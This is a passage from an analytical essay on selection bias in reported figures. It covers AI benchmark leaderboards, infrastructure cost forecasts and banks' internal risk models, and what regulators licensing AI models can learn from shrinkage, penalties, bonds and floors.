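### Public leaderboards

Public leaderboards usually have more questions than these selection sets, and the effect there is smaller. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 benchmarks from the published results on each task. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries tested on 500 software problems, they drew 268 problems at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked the entries again on that draw. They recorded how much better the winner did on the draw than on all 500 problems, and averaged this excess over 5,000 draws. They then multiplied the average by 0.73, the square root of 268/500, because scores on the full set are less noisy.

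The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. This 0.9-point difference is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test cannot determine.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. The correction also depends on how close the models' scores are. Two tests of customer-service agents each had 114 tasks and seven models, but the correction was 2.2 points on the test with five models in the leading group and 0.18 points on the test with a clear leader.

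To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the top model's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it removed 85% of the winner's average bias but only about a fifth of the winner's typical error. Shrinkage in the self-improvement loops showed the same pattern, because a statistical correction can estimate how lucky winners are on average but not how lucky a particular winner was.

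The method also misses selection made before a model reached the leaderboard. A provider that privately tested ten versions and submitted one appears as a single entry. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases their correction does not cover. Their figures therefore measure only part of the overstatement in scores from such providers.

### A gap that is mostly not luck

A reported score can differ from a more cautious figure for reasons other than selection. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on maths and law questions, using two tuning programs and four budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the program.

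The paper's own method stayed within 0.2 points of the reference on average. It splits a separate pool of questions in two, uses one half to set a weight for each prompt left on the shortlist after tuning, and scores the weighted mix on the other half. It does this for ten different splits and averages the results.

The comparison favours this method because the reference describes the same weighted mix. A prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. The best prompt would beat the reference even if luck played no part.

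Zhang and colleagues compared each reported score with how the rule it described performed on fresh data. The average size of the error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for their own method. Selection can therefore have inflated the best prompts' scores by at most about a fifth of a point on average. The rest of the gap reflects the difference between using the best prompt and using a mixture. A licensing regulator would need to specify that a reported figure must describe the version the developer will release. Otherwise, a developer and an auditor could reach different but correct figures because they evaluated different versions.

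### From test scores to licences

If the benchmark measures safety, an inflated score understates the risk, and an error of a few points can be large relative to the failure rate. On the 50-task test with the largest correction, the leader's score falls from 86.8% to 82.9%, so its failure rate rises from 13.2% to 17.1%. If those failures were dangerous answers, the model would give almost 30% more of them than its developer reported.

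The main advantage of a fresh test for a regulator is that it works even if the regulator doesn't know how the developer chose the model. Hu and Tang could shrink the loops' figures because they had every candidate's answers, including those of candidates the program rejected. A regulator would depend on the developer for such records, and a provider like those in the Arena could leave out its private variants.

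The test has to stay fresh, which is difficult. Hu and Tang later found 12 questions in their TREC test set whose exact wording also appeared in the pool used for selection and feedback. Removing them did not change the conclusions, but a developer that trains on most of the public internet could have seen far more of a regulator's questions. Letting a developer retake the same test would also turn it into a selection set.

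A fresh test used to decide which models pass needs many more than 64 questions, because a model that answers safely 85% of the time has a 14% chance of scoring at least 90% on 64 new questions. Using the scores to decide who passes also brings the bias back, as in the worked licensing round.

A test of this size is too small to rule out rare failures. A model that answers all 64 questions safely could still fail on up to 4.6% of such questions, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 questions would take about 30,000 questions without a failure.

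Even a very large test would not be enough to correct a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, because there are no new catastrophes to sample. Fresh questions can correct the test results used in the estimate, but not the developer's choice of assumptions about misuse and safeguards.

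## Infrastructure projects approved on their promoters' forecasts

The final cost of a railway or a dam is known once it is built, so researchers can compare it with the forecast, and they have done so for decades. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) analyses 2,062 public projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. A project's promoters, the people who want it built, usually forecast its costs and benefits themselves and compete with other promoters for the same public money. A low cost estimate improves their chances, just as a low risk estimate helps an AI developer seeking a licence.

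### Why honest estimates leave a record of overruns

In *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects*, Quirk and Terasawa (1986) offered an explanation for cost overruns that does not depend on bad incentives. Economists at the time usually attributed overruns to defence contracts that covered a supplier's costs and added a fee, but private companies that built first-of-a-kind plants were overrunning almost as badly.

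Suppose a government is considering many railways, each of which would cost $1 billion and be worth $1.1 billion to the public. Honest estimators arrive at $0.8 billion, $1 billion or $1.2 billion equally often, so their estimates are right on average. The government builds a railway only if the estimate is below $1.1 billion. The railways it builds have an average estimate of $0.9 billion but cost $1 billion each, an average overrun of 11%. Those with an estimate of $1.2 billion would have come in under budget, but the government never builds them, so the record contains no underruns.

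If the errors are twice as large, the estimates are $0.6 billion, $1 billion and $1.4 billion. The government again builds the first two kinds, and the overrun rises to 25%. This illustrates the second part of Quirk and Terasawa's argument, that the gap grows with uncertainty, which would explain why pioneer projects do so badly. Their general proof lets true costs differ, but it assumes that certain quantities always move in the same direction. The result on uncertainty needs a stronger version of that assumption.

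Decisions made after approval have the same effect. If the promoters abandon a project when a revised estimate comes in high, it never gets a final cost either.

The working-paper version, *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986), also finds a bias that exists before anyone selects a project. Estimators who add up the costs of a project's parts, which is the most accurate method, underestimate the total because they leave out the value of information. This bias grows with uncertainty only under rather strict conditions.

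### Flyvbjerg's case for deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg argues in *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013) that promoters also understate costs on purpose. In his data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries, inflation-adjusted costs exceeded the estimates on which governments had approved the projects by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. About nine in ten projects overran, and estimates did not become more accurate over 70 years. In the larger collection, Flyvbjerg and Bester find average overruns of 24% for roads, 40% for rail and 85% for dams.

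Rail promoters also overestimated demand. In a separate sample that Flyvbjerg describes, new railways carried on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast. The Channel Tunnel's promoters told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction cost 80% more than planned.

Flyvbjerg considers three explanations. He rejects technical error because honest errors should average about zero and forecasters should have learned from them. Optimism bias, an unintended tendency to expect things to go well, fits the figures better, but he doubts that it could persist among experienced professionals. The remaining explanation is strategic understatement, which helps a project win funding.

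The argument against technical error overlooks selection, because honest errors average zero across all proposals but not necessarily across the approved ones. Unbiased forecasters also have no average error to correct, although more precise methods would have reduced the overruns. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) makes this objection and shows that selection can produce overruns even when the original forecasts are unbiased. Its examples from a project database suggest that the effect may be substantial, though it finds that the ratio of benefits to costs remains useful for choosing projects even when both are very uncertain.

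Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that selection could produce such a record of overruns even if every estimate were honest. They still conclude, citing very small p-values, that the main problem is bias rather than error. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overruns, but it does not rule out selection.

Interviews provide better evidence of strategic understatement of costs. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes a planner who repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger forecasts to please a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the project went wrong, the politician blamed the planner's staff. Another planner said that people in the job often know the real costs but find it hard to report them, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. These accounts establish that strategic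 understatement happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes.

Road traffic fits neither explanation well. Actual traffic was on average 9.5% above the forecast, even though promoters have a reason to forecast heavy traffic and selection should favour roads with forecasts that are too high. Either the forecasts had little influence on which roads were built, or they were already too low before selection.

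### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticize the 2002 study behind the 258-project figures. They call error or lie a false choice and attribute overruns mainly to project complexity and changes in scope. They also call the sample unrepresentative and say it should have had 383 projects. They argue that the study inflates overruns by measuring from the decision to build instead of from the later signing of contracts.

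For a regulator, Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the better starting point for measuring cost overruns. They compare the final cost with the estimate at the time of approval, which is the estimate that influenced the decision. Comparing the final cost with the contract price shows how well the builder kept to the contract, but the government has already approved the project by the time that price is set.

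Their answer on representativeness is weaker. They agree that the sample is not representative, but argue that the true overruns are probably larger, because badly managed projects tend to withhold their data. That may well be true of finished projects. But as a sample of everything promoters proposed, it leaves out the rejected projects, whose estimates were more likely to be too high, and adding another 125 finished projects would not fix that.

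Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cite the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found overruns in only 34% of 542 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the institute removed 56 projects with extreme overruns and assumed no early overrun where early costs were missing. In a smaller set of 51 projects that the institute researched itself, 65% overran, and the average overrun across all 51 was 52%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues seem right that overruns are common and large. In explaining the cause, however, they repeat the claim that honest errors would be close to random, which is true only before projects are selected.

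The argument continued in Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*. The paper contends that flawed methods produced the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and how much it will cost.

### Whether final costs can reveal the cause

Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the average overrun in transport projects at 28% and the share of projects that overran at 86%. The model from the worked licensing round can reproduce both numbers without assuming that any promoter is dishonest. Suppose the true differences between proposals in cost relative to benefits are as large as the errors in the estimates. If the government approves the best-looking 28% of proposals, 86% of those approved will overrun. A uniform understatement of costs, with no selection, gives the same result.

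| | Honest estimates, strict approval | Understated estimates, everything approved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals approved | 28% | 100% |
| Typical gap between estimate and true cost, all proposals | None | True cost 28% higher |
| Typical size of the random error | Factor of 1.34 | Factor of 1.26 |
| Built projects that overrun | 86% | 86% |
| Typical overrun among built projects | 28% | 28% |

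The calculation treats the average overrun as the typical one, although a few extreme projects raise the real average. It also assumes that governments decide on the estimates alone. If they choose projects mainly for political reasons, selection explains less of the overrun. But the two columns differ only in what happens across all proposals and in the size of the random error. Neither can be inferred from the final costs of built projects without further assumptions.

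Rejected projects have no final cost, so a researcher would have to compare promoters' cost estimates with independent ones for a random sample of all proposals. If the promoters' estimates were lower on average, that would suggest understatement or optimism.

Evidence is mixed on whether private finance reduces cost overruns. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, cites a review for the British Treasury in which ordinary public projects overran by an average of 47%, and privately financed ones by only 1%. Park attributes this to private investors having little reason to distort a forecast when their own money is at risk. The review itself, which included only 11 privately financed projects, credited more careful preparation and the transfer of risk to the private partner. Quirk and Terasawa's pioneer plants also had private backing, yet their costs rose enormously.

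### Reference class forecasting

A regulator can correct a forecast without knowing why earlier ones were too low. In reference class forecasting, it chooses a group of comparable finished projects and works out how far each exceeded its estimate. It then decides what chance of an overrun it will accept and raises the new estimate by the percentage, called an uplift, that would have covered the overruns on all but that share of the finished projects. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003.

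*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports published cost uplifts for rail of 40% for a 50% chance of an overrun and 68% for a 10% chance. Suppose a promoter estimates that a railway will cost $1 billion and bring benefits worth $1.5 billion. A government that accepts a 50% chance of an overrun would budget $1.4 billion and approve the line, while one that accepts only a 10% chance would budget $1.68 billion and reject it.

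Unlike shrinkage, the uplift raises every cost estimate in the class by the same percentage, however low or high the estimate is, so the projects' ranking by cost stays the same.

Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies warning that promoters may also submit a lower figure because they know an uplift will follow. If the railway will cost $1.4 billion, a promoter that wants the government to see $1 billion after the 40% uplift can report $714 million. Once enough promoters do this, finished projects will exceed their estimates by 96%, and the 40% uplift will be far too small.

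Experts disagreed about whether the method could deal with deliberate understatement. According to Park, Flyvbjerg thought its potential was low where politics was the main cause of the error. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired the method, thought it could help with both kinds of error if an independent agency did the check, because the method relies on past results instead of the promoter's reasoning.

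### What the evaluations found

Park compared 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 with the earlier Treasury review. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Of the later projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. If each project had an even chance of staying within budget, a result at least that good would occur about one time in ten, so the difference from the target may be due to chance. In a group of 68 American projects without reference class forecasting, 53% stayed within budget, against a target of 70%, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

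The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit. The 38% figure came from a different study, which covered many kinds of public project. Park measured costs only from the point where the design was complete, after much of the usual increase had happened. The American projects overran by an average of only 7.7% without the method, though their budgets included larger reserves. Park also left out cancelled projects.

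A larger budget will reduce overruns even if the government chooses the same projects and spends the same amount on them. The British results therefore show that budgets became more realistic, which is useful in itself, but do not show that the government chose better projects. Individual forecasts also remained poor, with final costs ranging from 58% below budget to 176% above it.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found mixed but generally favourable results. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, the method made forecasts more accurate. A long-running study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement, because the people who applied the correction were part of the same political process as those who made the estimate. An Icelandic study found no urgent need for the method, since the road authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate.

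Choosing the comparison group is often difficult. A broad group such as "roads" contains very different projects, while a narrow one may have too few projects to give a reliable distribution. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one study proposes comparing planned ones with other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

One of the reviewed studies, which examined decisions as well as budgets, applied the method to 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed between 1975 and 2015. The correction would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and it would not have improved the programme's overall economic performance.

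### Corrections learned only from approved projects

Good projects can be rejected when a correction is calculated only from data on approved ones. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) illustrates this with an entrepreneur who chooses projects by their estimated revenue. Each project costs c, and its true revenue is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimate equals the true revenue with probability p and is otherwise a random number from the same range. The estimates are therefore right on average across all projects.

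The entrepreneur doesn't know this. She looks at her finished projects, calculates by how much their estimates exceeded their revenues on average, and subtracts that amount, b, from every new estimate. She goes ahead if the result is at least c, so her cut-off for the original estimate is c + b. Among the projects that pass, the average gap is (1 − p)(c + b)/2. The correction stops changing when this gap equals the b she already uses:

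b = c(1 − p)/(1 + p)

In an example with c = 0.4 and p = 0.5, she starts with no correction and accepts estimates of 0.4 or more, which turn out to be too high by 0.1 on average. She then raises her cut-off to 0.5, but the estimates that pass it are too high by 0.125 on average. If she keeps recalculating the correction from the latest projects, it settles at 0.133 and the cut-off at 0.533.

The best cut-off is only 0.3. Half of all estimates are pure noise, so a project with an estimate of 0.3 still has an expected revenue of 0.4, which covers its cost. The entrepreneur now rejects every project with an estimate between 0.3 and 0.533, almost a quarter of all proposals, although these projects would make money on average. Her expected profit is 9% lower than if she had taken the estimates at face value.

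Her correction is right on average for the projects she accepts but wrong for almost every individual project. A project with the highest possible estimate, 1, returns 0.75 on average, so she should subtract 0.25. A project that barely passes returns 0.517 on average, so she should subtract less than 0.02. The correction affects her decision only in borderline cases, where the average gap she subtracts is too large.

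The problem would remain even if her predecessors had all used the best cut-off of 0.3. Their records would still show an average gap of 0.075, and she would subtract that amount from an estimate at the cut-off when she should add 0.1.

A distorted correction can still be better than none. Antler and Bachi give a second example in which true revenues and errors both follow a standard bell curve and a project costs 1, far more than the average project earns. An entrepreneur who takes estimates at face value uses a cut-off of 1 and loses money overall. The distorted correction raises the cut-off to about 2.34, above the best value of 2, but still earns about nine-tenths of the highest possible profit. The examples differ in that the average proposal is worth accepting in the first but not in the second, and a regulator cannot tell directly from a record of approved projects which situation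 it is in.

The record contains more information than the average gap. If the entrepreneur in the first example sorted her finished projects by their estimates, she would find that those estimated at 0.6 earned 0.55 and those estimated at 1 earned 0.75. A straight line through these points reaches 0.4, the cost of a project, at an estimate of 0.3, which is the correct cut-off. Correcting estimates with this line amounts to shrinkage. It works here because the relationship is a straight line, even in the range where she has approved nothing. A regulator could check that assumption by approving a few projects just below its cut-off, if a mistake would be tolerable.

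It would also have to keep the original estimates. Antler and Bachi contrast their result with an earlier model by the economist Philippe Jehiel, in which the record contains the revenues of finished projects but not the estimates that led to their approval. In Jehiel's model, an entrepreneur makes new estimates for the old projects and looks at how those with estimates similar to her current proposal's turned out. The old projects had all been selected once already, so they did better than a new proposal with the same estimate would, and she sets her cut-off for approval too low.

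## Bank capital set by banks' own risk models

Banks provide better evidence than railways of whether underestimates are honest errors or deliberate, which a railway's final cost cannot show. Banks estimate the risk of thousands of loans and learn within a year which borrowers defaulted, and several banks often estimate the risk of the same borrower.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. Shareholders bear losses first, so regulators require banks to have a minimum amount of it. Under the Basel standards, international rules that bank supervisors negotiate, a company loan without collateral traditionally needed capital equal to 8% of the loan, however safe the company was. Since 2007, German banks have been able to use their own models instead, if supervisors approve them. Each bank estimates the probability that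 a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement.

A low estimate saves the bank money, because capital usually costs more than borrowed funds. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate that an unsecured €100 million loan needs about €6.1 million of capital if its estimated probability of default is 0.54%, but about €5.2 million if it is 0.38%. Every reduction in the estimate lowers the requirement a little, so there is no cut-off the bank has to get below.

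Supervisors examine each model before the bank may use it, and the bank must adjust a model whose estimates turn out to be wrong. But many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors also can't easily check inputs that are matters of opinion, such as the quality of a company's management.

### German loans inside and outside the model-based rules

Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 adopted the model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement could depend on its default estimates for some loans but not for others. The bank reported estimates for both. The table compares the average estimates for 2008 to 2012 with what happened over the following year.

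| Loans by the same 45 banks | Average estimated probability of default | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate determines capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate does not determine capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. Weaker models do not explain this, because the models used to set capital requirements were slightly better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not.

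Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two or more of these banks in the same year, where the estimate determined capital at one bank but not at another. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower, although both banks were estimating the same probability for the same company. Differences between borrowers therefore do not explain the gap either.

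The next table divides the loans under the model-based rules into four equal groups by reported probability of default.

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults divided by reported | Capital per €100 lent, from reports | Capital per €100 lent, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
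| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the uncollateralised part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They attribute the pattern in the table to incentives, because under the formula a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital most when the estimate is already low.

Honest errors could explain only part of this pattern. If they were the only cause, the lowest reported figures would tend to be too low and the highest too high, but actual defaults exceeded even the highest figures by about a fifth.

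Selection may also have occurred through lending. A bank whose model gives an unusually low estimate of a company's risk needs less capital to lend to it, so the bank can offer better terms and is more likely to win the business. Behn and colleagues call this a winner's curse and cannot rule it out. Two of their results fit it well. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and they underestimated risk more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before.

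Interest rates suggest that the banks knew their risk estimates were too low. A bank that really considered a company safe should charge it less, but the average rate was 8.8% on loans under the model-based rules and 7.9% on the others. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Interest rates also depend on factors other than the risk of default.

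The underestimation was also greatest at the banks with the least capital, while the banks with the most capital overestimated. This fits deliberate understatement, since a bank that is short of capital gains most from a low estimate. But such a bank also has the most reason to pick loans that an honestly built model rates as safe.

### Several banks' estimates for the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested whether banks short of capital simply pick different loans. They used American data on syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Fifteen large banks reported default estimates for these loans between 2010 and 2013, and Plosser and Santos compared each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

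One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risks. A bank whose core capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave default estimates that were 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Arithmetic alone would produce the opposite pattern, because lower risk estimates raise a bank's capital ratio.

To test for picking, Plosser and Santos measured the share of available loans that each bank joined. Choosier banks reported lower estimates, as expected from the selection effect, but the link with capital remained after allowing for this. The link was even stronger for new loans on which the reporting bank was the lead bank. A lead bank earns fees and maintains a client relationship, so it is less likely to have joined because its estimate happened to be low.

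The link was weaker for publicly traded companies, because more is known about them and banks have less room for judgement. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks left out of their estimates information they used to set those rates.

The comparison is between banks, so it would miss any understatement of risk that they all shared. Some of the banks were still waiting for permission to use their estimates to calculate capital requirements. In the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) still find that banks with less capital report lower risks. Selection therefore seems to explain some of the differences between banks, but probably not the link with capital.

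### Trading losses when capital is short

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk at the 99% level, the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An honest and accurate bank should average about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky its trades are, because a riskier bank should report a higher value-at-risk.

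Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected number. It was only 0.09 before 2007, which means that the banks were overstating their risk, and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

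When a bank's equity (its shareholders' capital relative to its assets) was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after accounting for lasting differences between banks and market turmoil that affected all of them. Begley and colleagues calculate that these extra exceptions correspond to an understatement of about 20%. The banks' figures were least reliable during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed them. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions.

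A bank hit by unexpected losses could have both less equity and an outdated model, without any intention to mislead. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a Basel rule that puts a bank under closer scrutiny once it has had five exceptions in a year. A bank just below that threshold has a strong reason to report cautiously, while one that expects to cross it anyway has less reason to. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer.

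This test is weaker than it looks because it has only 24 observations of banks in the higher group, and banks with many recent exceptions will include those with the worst models. The link with equity is more convincing, particularly because it was stronger at banks that traded more and at banks whose share price had just fallen.

Banks can lower their reported risk without entering a false number, through estimate shopping among the methods that the rules permit. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova find in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk varies systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank uses. They also find that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods.

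### Counting the bad days

Supervisors backtest value-at-risk by counting the exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year. This count determines the multiplier that converts the bank's risk figure into a capital requirement. Under the Basel Committee's current standards, the multiplier is 1.50 for up to four exceptions (the green zone), rises from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine (the amber zone), and is 2.00 for ten or more (the red zone).

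The banks that Begley and colleagues studied faced multipliers of 3 to 4, so their largest possible surcharge was also a third. The multiplier used to apply to value-at-risk, but according to the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the calculation now starts from expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days.

The table shows how the test treats honest and dishonest banks. The calculations assume that daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, and that a bank understates all its risk figures by the same percentage. The last column multiplies the understated figure by the average multiplier.

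| Understatement | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone | Average capital requirement (honest bank = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% | 100 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 52% | 46% | 2% | 96 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 11% | 63% | 26% | 96 |
| 30% | 12.9 | 0.3% | 16% | 84% | 91 |

In any one year, an honest bank has an 11% chance of a surcharge, and a bank that understates its risk by 20% has an 11% chance of avoiding one. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve implies, which makes a surcharge easier to avoid. If losses follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common alternative with fatter tails, a 20% understatement causes only about five exceptions a year, and the bank avoids a surcharge 44% of the time.

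Moving the threshold for a surcharge would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If supervisors imposed a surcharge only from seven exceptions, an honest bank's chance of incurring it would fall to 1.4%. But a model whose losses exceed the estimate on 3% of days would then pass 37.5% of the time, according to *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* in the Saudi central bank's (SAMA) rulebook. The Basel Committee chose three zones to balance the two kinds of error.

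The more serious problem, shown in the last column, is that understatement lowers the capital requirement even after the surcharges, and even if the bank does it every year. Because the multiplier can rise by at most a third, a bank that reports less than three-quarters of its true risk needs less capital in the red zone than it would need in the green zone if it reported honestly.

The deterrent therefore has to come from elsewhere. According to Begley and colleagues, a bank with five or more exceptions must prove that its model is sound, and in extreme cases supervisors can suspend the model and impose a less favourable standard formula. Both sanctions come months after the bank has benefited from a low figure.

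### What a penalty does to reports

A penalty can make an applicant report more cautiously than its best guess, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose an applicant gains c for each unit by which it lowers its report, and later pays a for each unit by which the true value exceeds that report. Call the report r and the true value θ, which the applicant does not know. The applicant chooses r to minimise its expected cost:

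expected cost = c × r + a × E[max(θ − r, 0)]

Raising the report by one unit costs c. It also saves a in every case where the true value turns out to be higher than the report. The applicant stops raising the report when the two are equal:

c = a × P(θ > r), so P(θ > r) = c/a

The applicant therefore reports the level it thinks the true value has a probability of c/a of exceeding. If c/a is 0.25, it reports its 75th percentile, the figure it thinks has a 75% chance of being high enough. If a is twice c, it reports its median. If a is no greater than c, the penalty fails to deter underreporting, because lowering the report never adds more to the expected penalty than it saves.

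Suppose a regulator fined a bank in proportion to how far each day's loss exceeded its reported value-at-risk. To make the bank report the loss that it will exceed on only 1% of days, the fine per euro of excess must be 100 times what the bank saves per day by reporting one euro less. Under the old multiplier of 3, and with the usual conversion from one-day to ten-day losses, each €1 million of reported value-at-risk required about €9.5 million of capital. If capital costs 5% a year more than borrowing, reporting €1 million less saves about €1,900 per trading day, so the fine would have to be about €190,000 for each €1 million of excess loss. Backtesting instead treats a loss slightly above the reported figure the same as one far above it.

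The formula also helps explain why banks understate more when they are short of capital. The gain c is largest when new capital is hardest to raise, but the penalty stays the same. If c triples, raising c/a from 0.25 to 0.75, a bank that reported its 75th percentile now reports its 25th.

Imperfect detection has the same effect. If the regulator detects an excess only with probability d, the expected penalty per unit is d × a, and the applicant reports the level that will be exceeded with probability c/(d × a). With c/a at 0.25, a regulator that detects half of all excesses receives the applicant's median estimate. If it detects a quarter or fewer, the penalty has no effect. A regulator can make up for poor detection with a higher penalty if applicants can pay it.

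A penalty can even remove the selection effect if applicants understand that effect. An applicant that knows low estimates tend to be too low expects to be penalized for the error, so it has a reason to shrink its own estimate toward the average. An applicant that reports its median would report the calibrated figure, given the bell curves of the worked licensing round and gains and penalties measured on the same log scale.

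An applicant that trusts its own estimate will only add a safety margin. Suppose every applicant in the worked case does this by reporting its 75th percentile, which is 4.7 times its estimate. With the cut-off still at 10 in 10,000, the licensed models are typically 1.3 times as dangerous as reported, down from 3.7 times, but fewer than a third of applicants get a licence.

A licence also changes the incentive, because the whole gain comes from meeting the cut-off. Suppose a licence is worth €50 million, the penalty is €4 million per unit of understatement, and an applicant expects its true figure to be 10 units above the cut-off. If it reports a figure at the cut-off, it gains €50 million and expects to pay €40 million, so it profits from understating. The penalty would have to exceed €5 million per unit to deter it, and would have to be higher still for an applicant closer to the cut-off.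 Bank capital rules avoid this problem because each small reduction in the estimate brings only a small gain.

### Applicants that cannot pay

An applicant can't lose more than it has. Suppose it considers every true value between 0 and 100 equally likely, gains €1 million for each unit by which it lowers its report, and owes €4 million for each unit by which the true value later exceeds the report. If it can pay any penalty, its best report is 75. If it has only €80 million, a report of 75 costs it an average of €87 million, with €75 million in lost savings and €12 million in penalties. A report of zero costs it an average of €72 million, all in penalties, so it reports zero.

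In this example, the penalty works only if the applicant has more than €100 million. Below that amount, raising the penalty rate makes no difference, because the applicant already expects to lose everything in the worst cases. Similarly, a surcharge next year means little to shareholders of a bank close to failure, who may have lost their investment by then. A legal maximum, such as the EU AI Act's cap on fines, limits a penalty in a similar way. The problem is worst when the excess takes the form of a rare catastrophe.

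The usual answer is a bond, money that the applicant deposits in advance and forfeits if its figure proves too low. With a bond of a little over €100 million, the applicant would again report 75. But the bond ties up money for as long as the risk lasts and keeps out small firms, including safe ones.

Insurance is cheaper for the applicant and adds a second estimate from a company that would have to pay for an error. But the applicant will prefer the insurer with the lowest price, so the winner's curse affects the insurer's estimate too. The regulator must also make sure the insurer could pay, especially if one accident could cause claims against many of its clients at once.

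### The output floor

A regulator can limit how much low figures reduce required capital, instead of penalising them. Under the output floor in the 2017 Basel standards, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk, used to calculate required capital) may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. For company loans that need 8% capital under the standard formula, this is equivalent to a minimum of 5.8%.

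If supervisors applied that minimum to each of the four groups of German loans, capital for the lowest group would rise from €1.90 to €5.80 per €100 lent, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. In the second group it would rise from €3.90 to €5.80, short of the €7.80 that defaults implied. The minimum would not change capital for the other two groups, although their estimates were too low as well.

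The floor applies to the bank's total, so high figures for some loans can offset low figures for others. A bank with equal amounts in all four groups would need an average of €6.50 of capital per €100 on its own figures. This is above the floor, so the floor would not raise the requirement, even though actual defaults implied €9.40.

The same standards also set a minimum for each default estimate, which is 0.05% for company loans. This would correct very little of the gap in the lowest group, where estimates already averaged 0.06% but 0.53% of loans defaulted.

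A floor on individual figures is more effective against the selection effect, because the effect is largest for the lowest reports. Suppose the regulator in the worked case treats every reported risk below 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 10,000. The same applicants get licences, but their true risk is typically 1.5 times the figure the regulator relies on, rather than 3.7 times. Unlike shrinkage, a floor does not require the regulator to know how noisy the estimates are.

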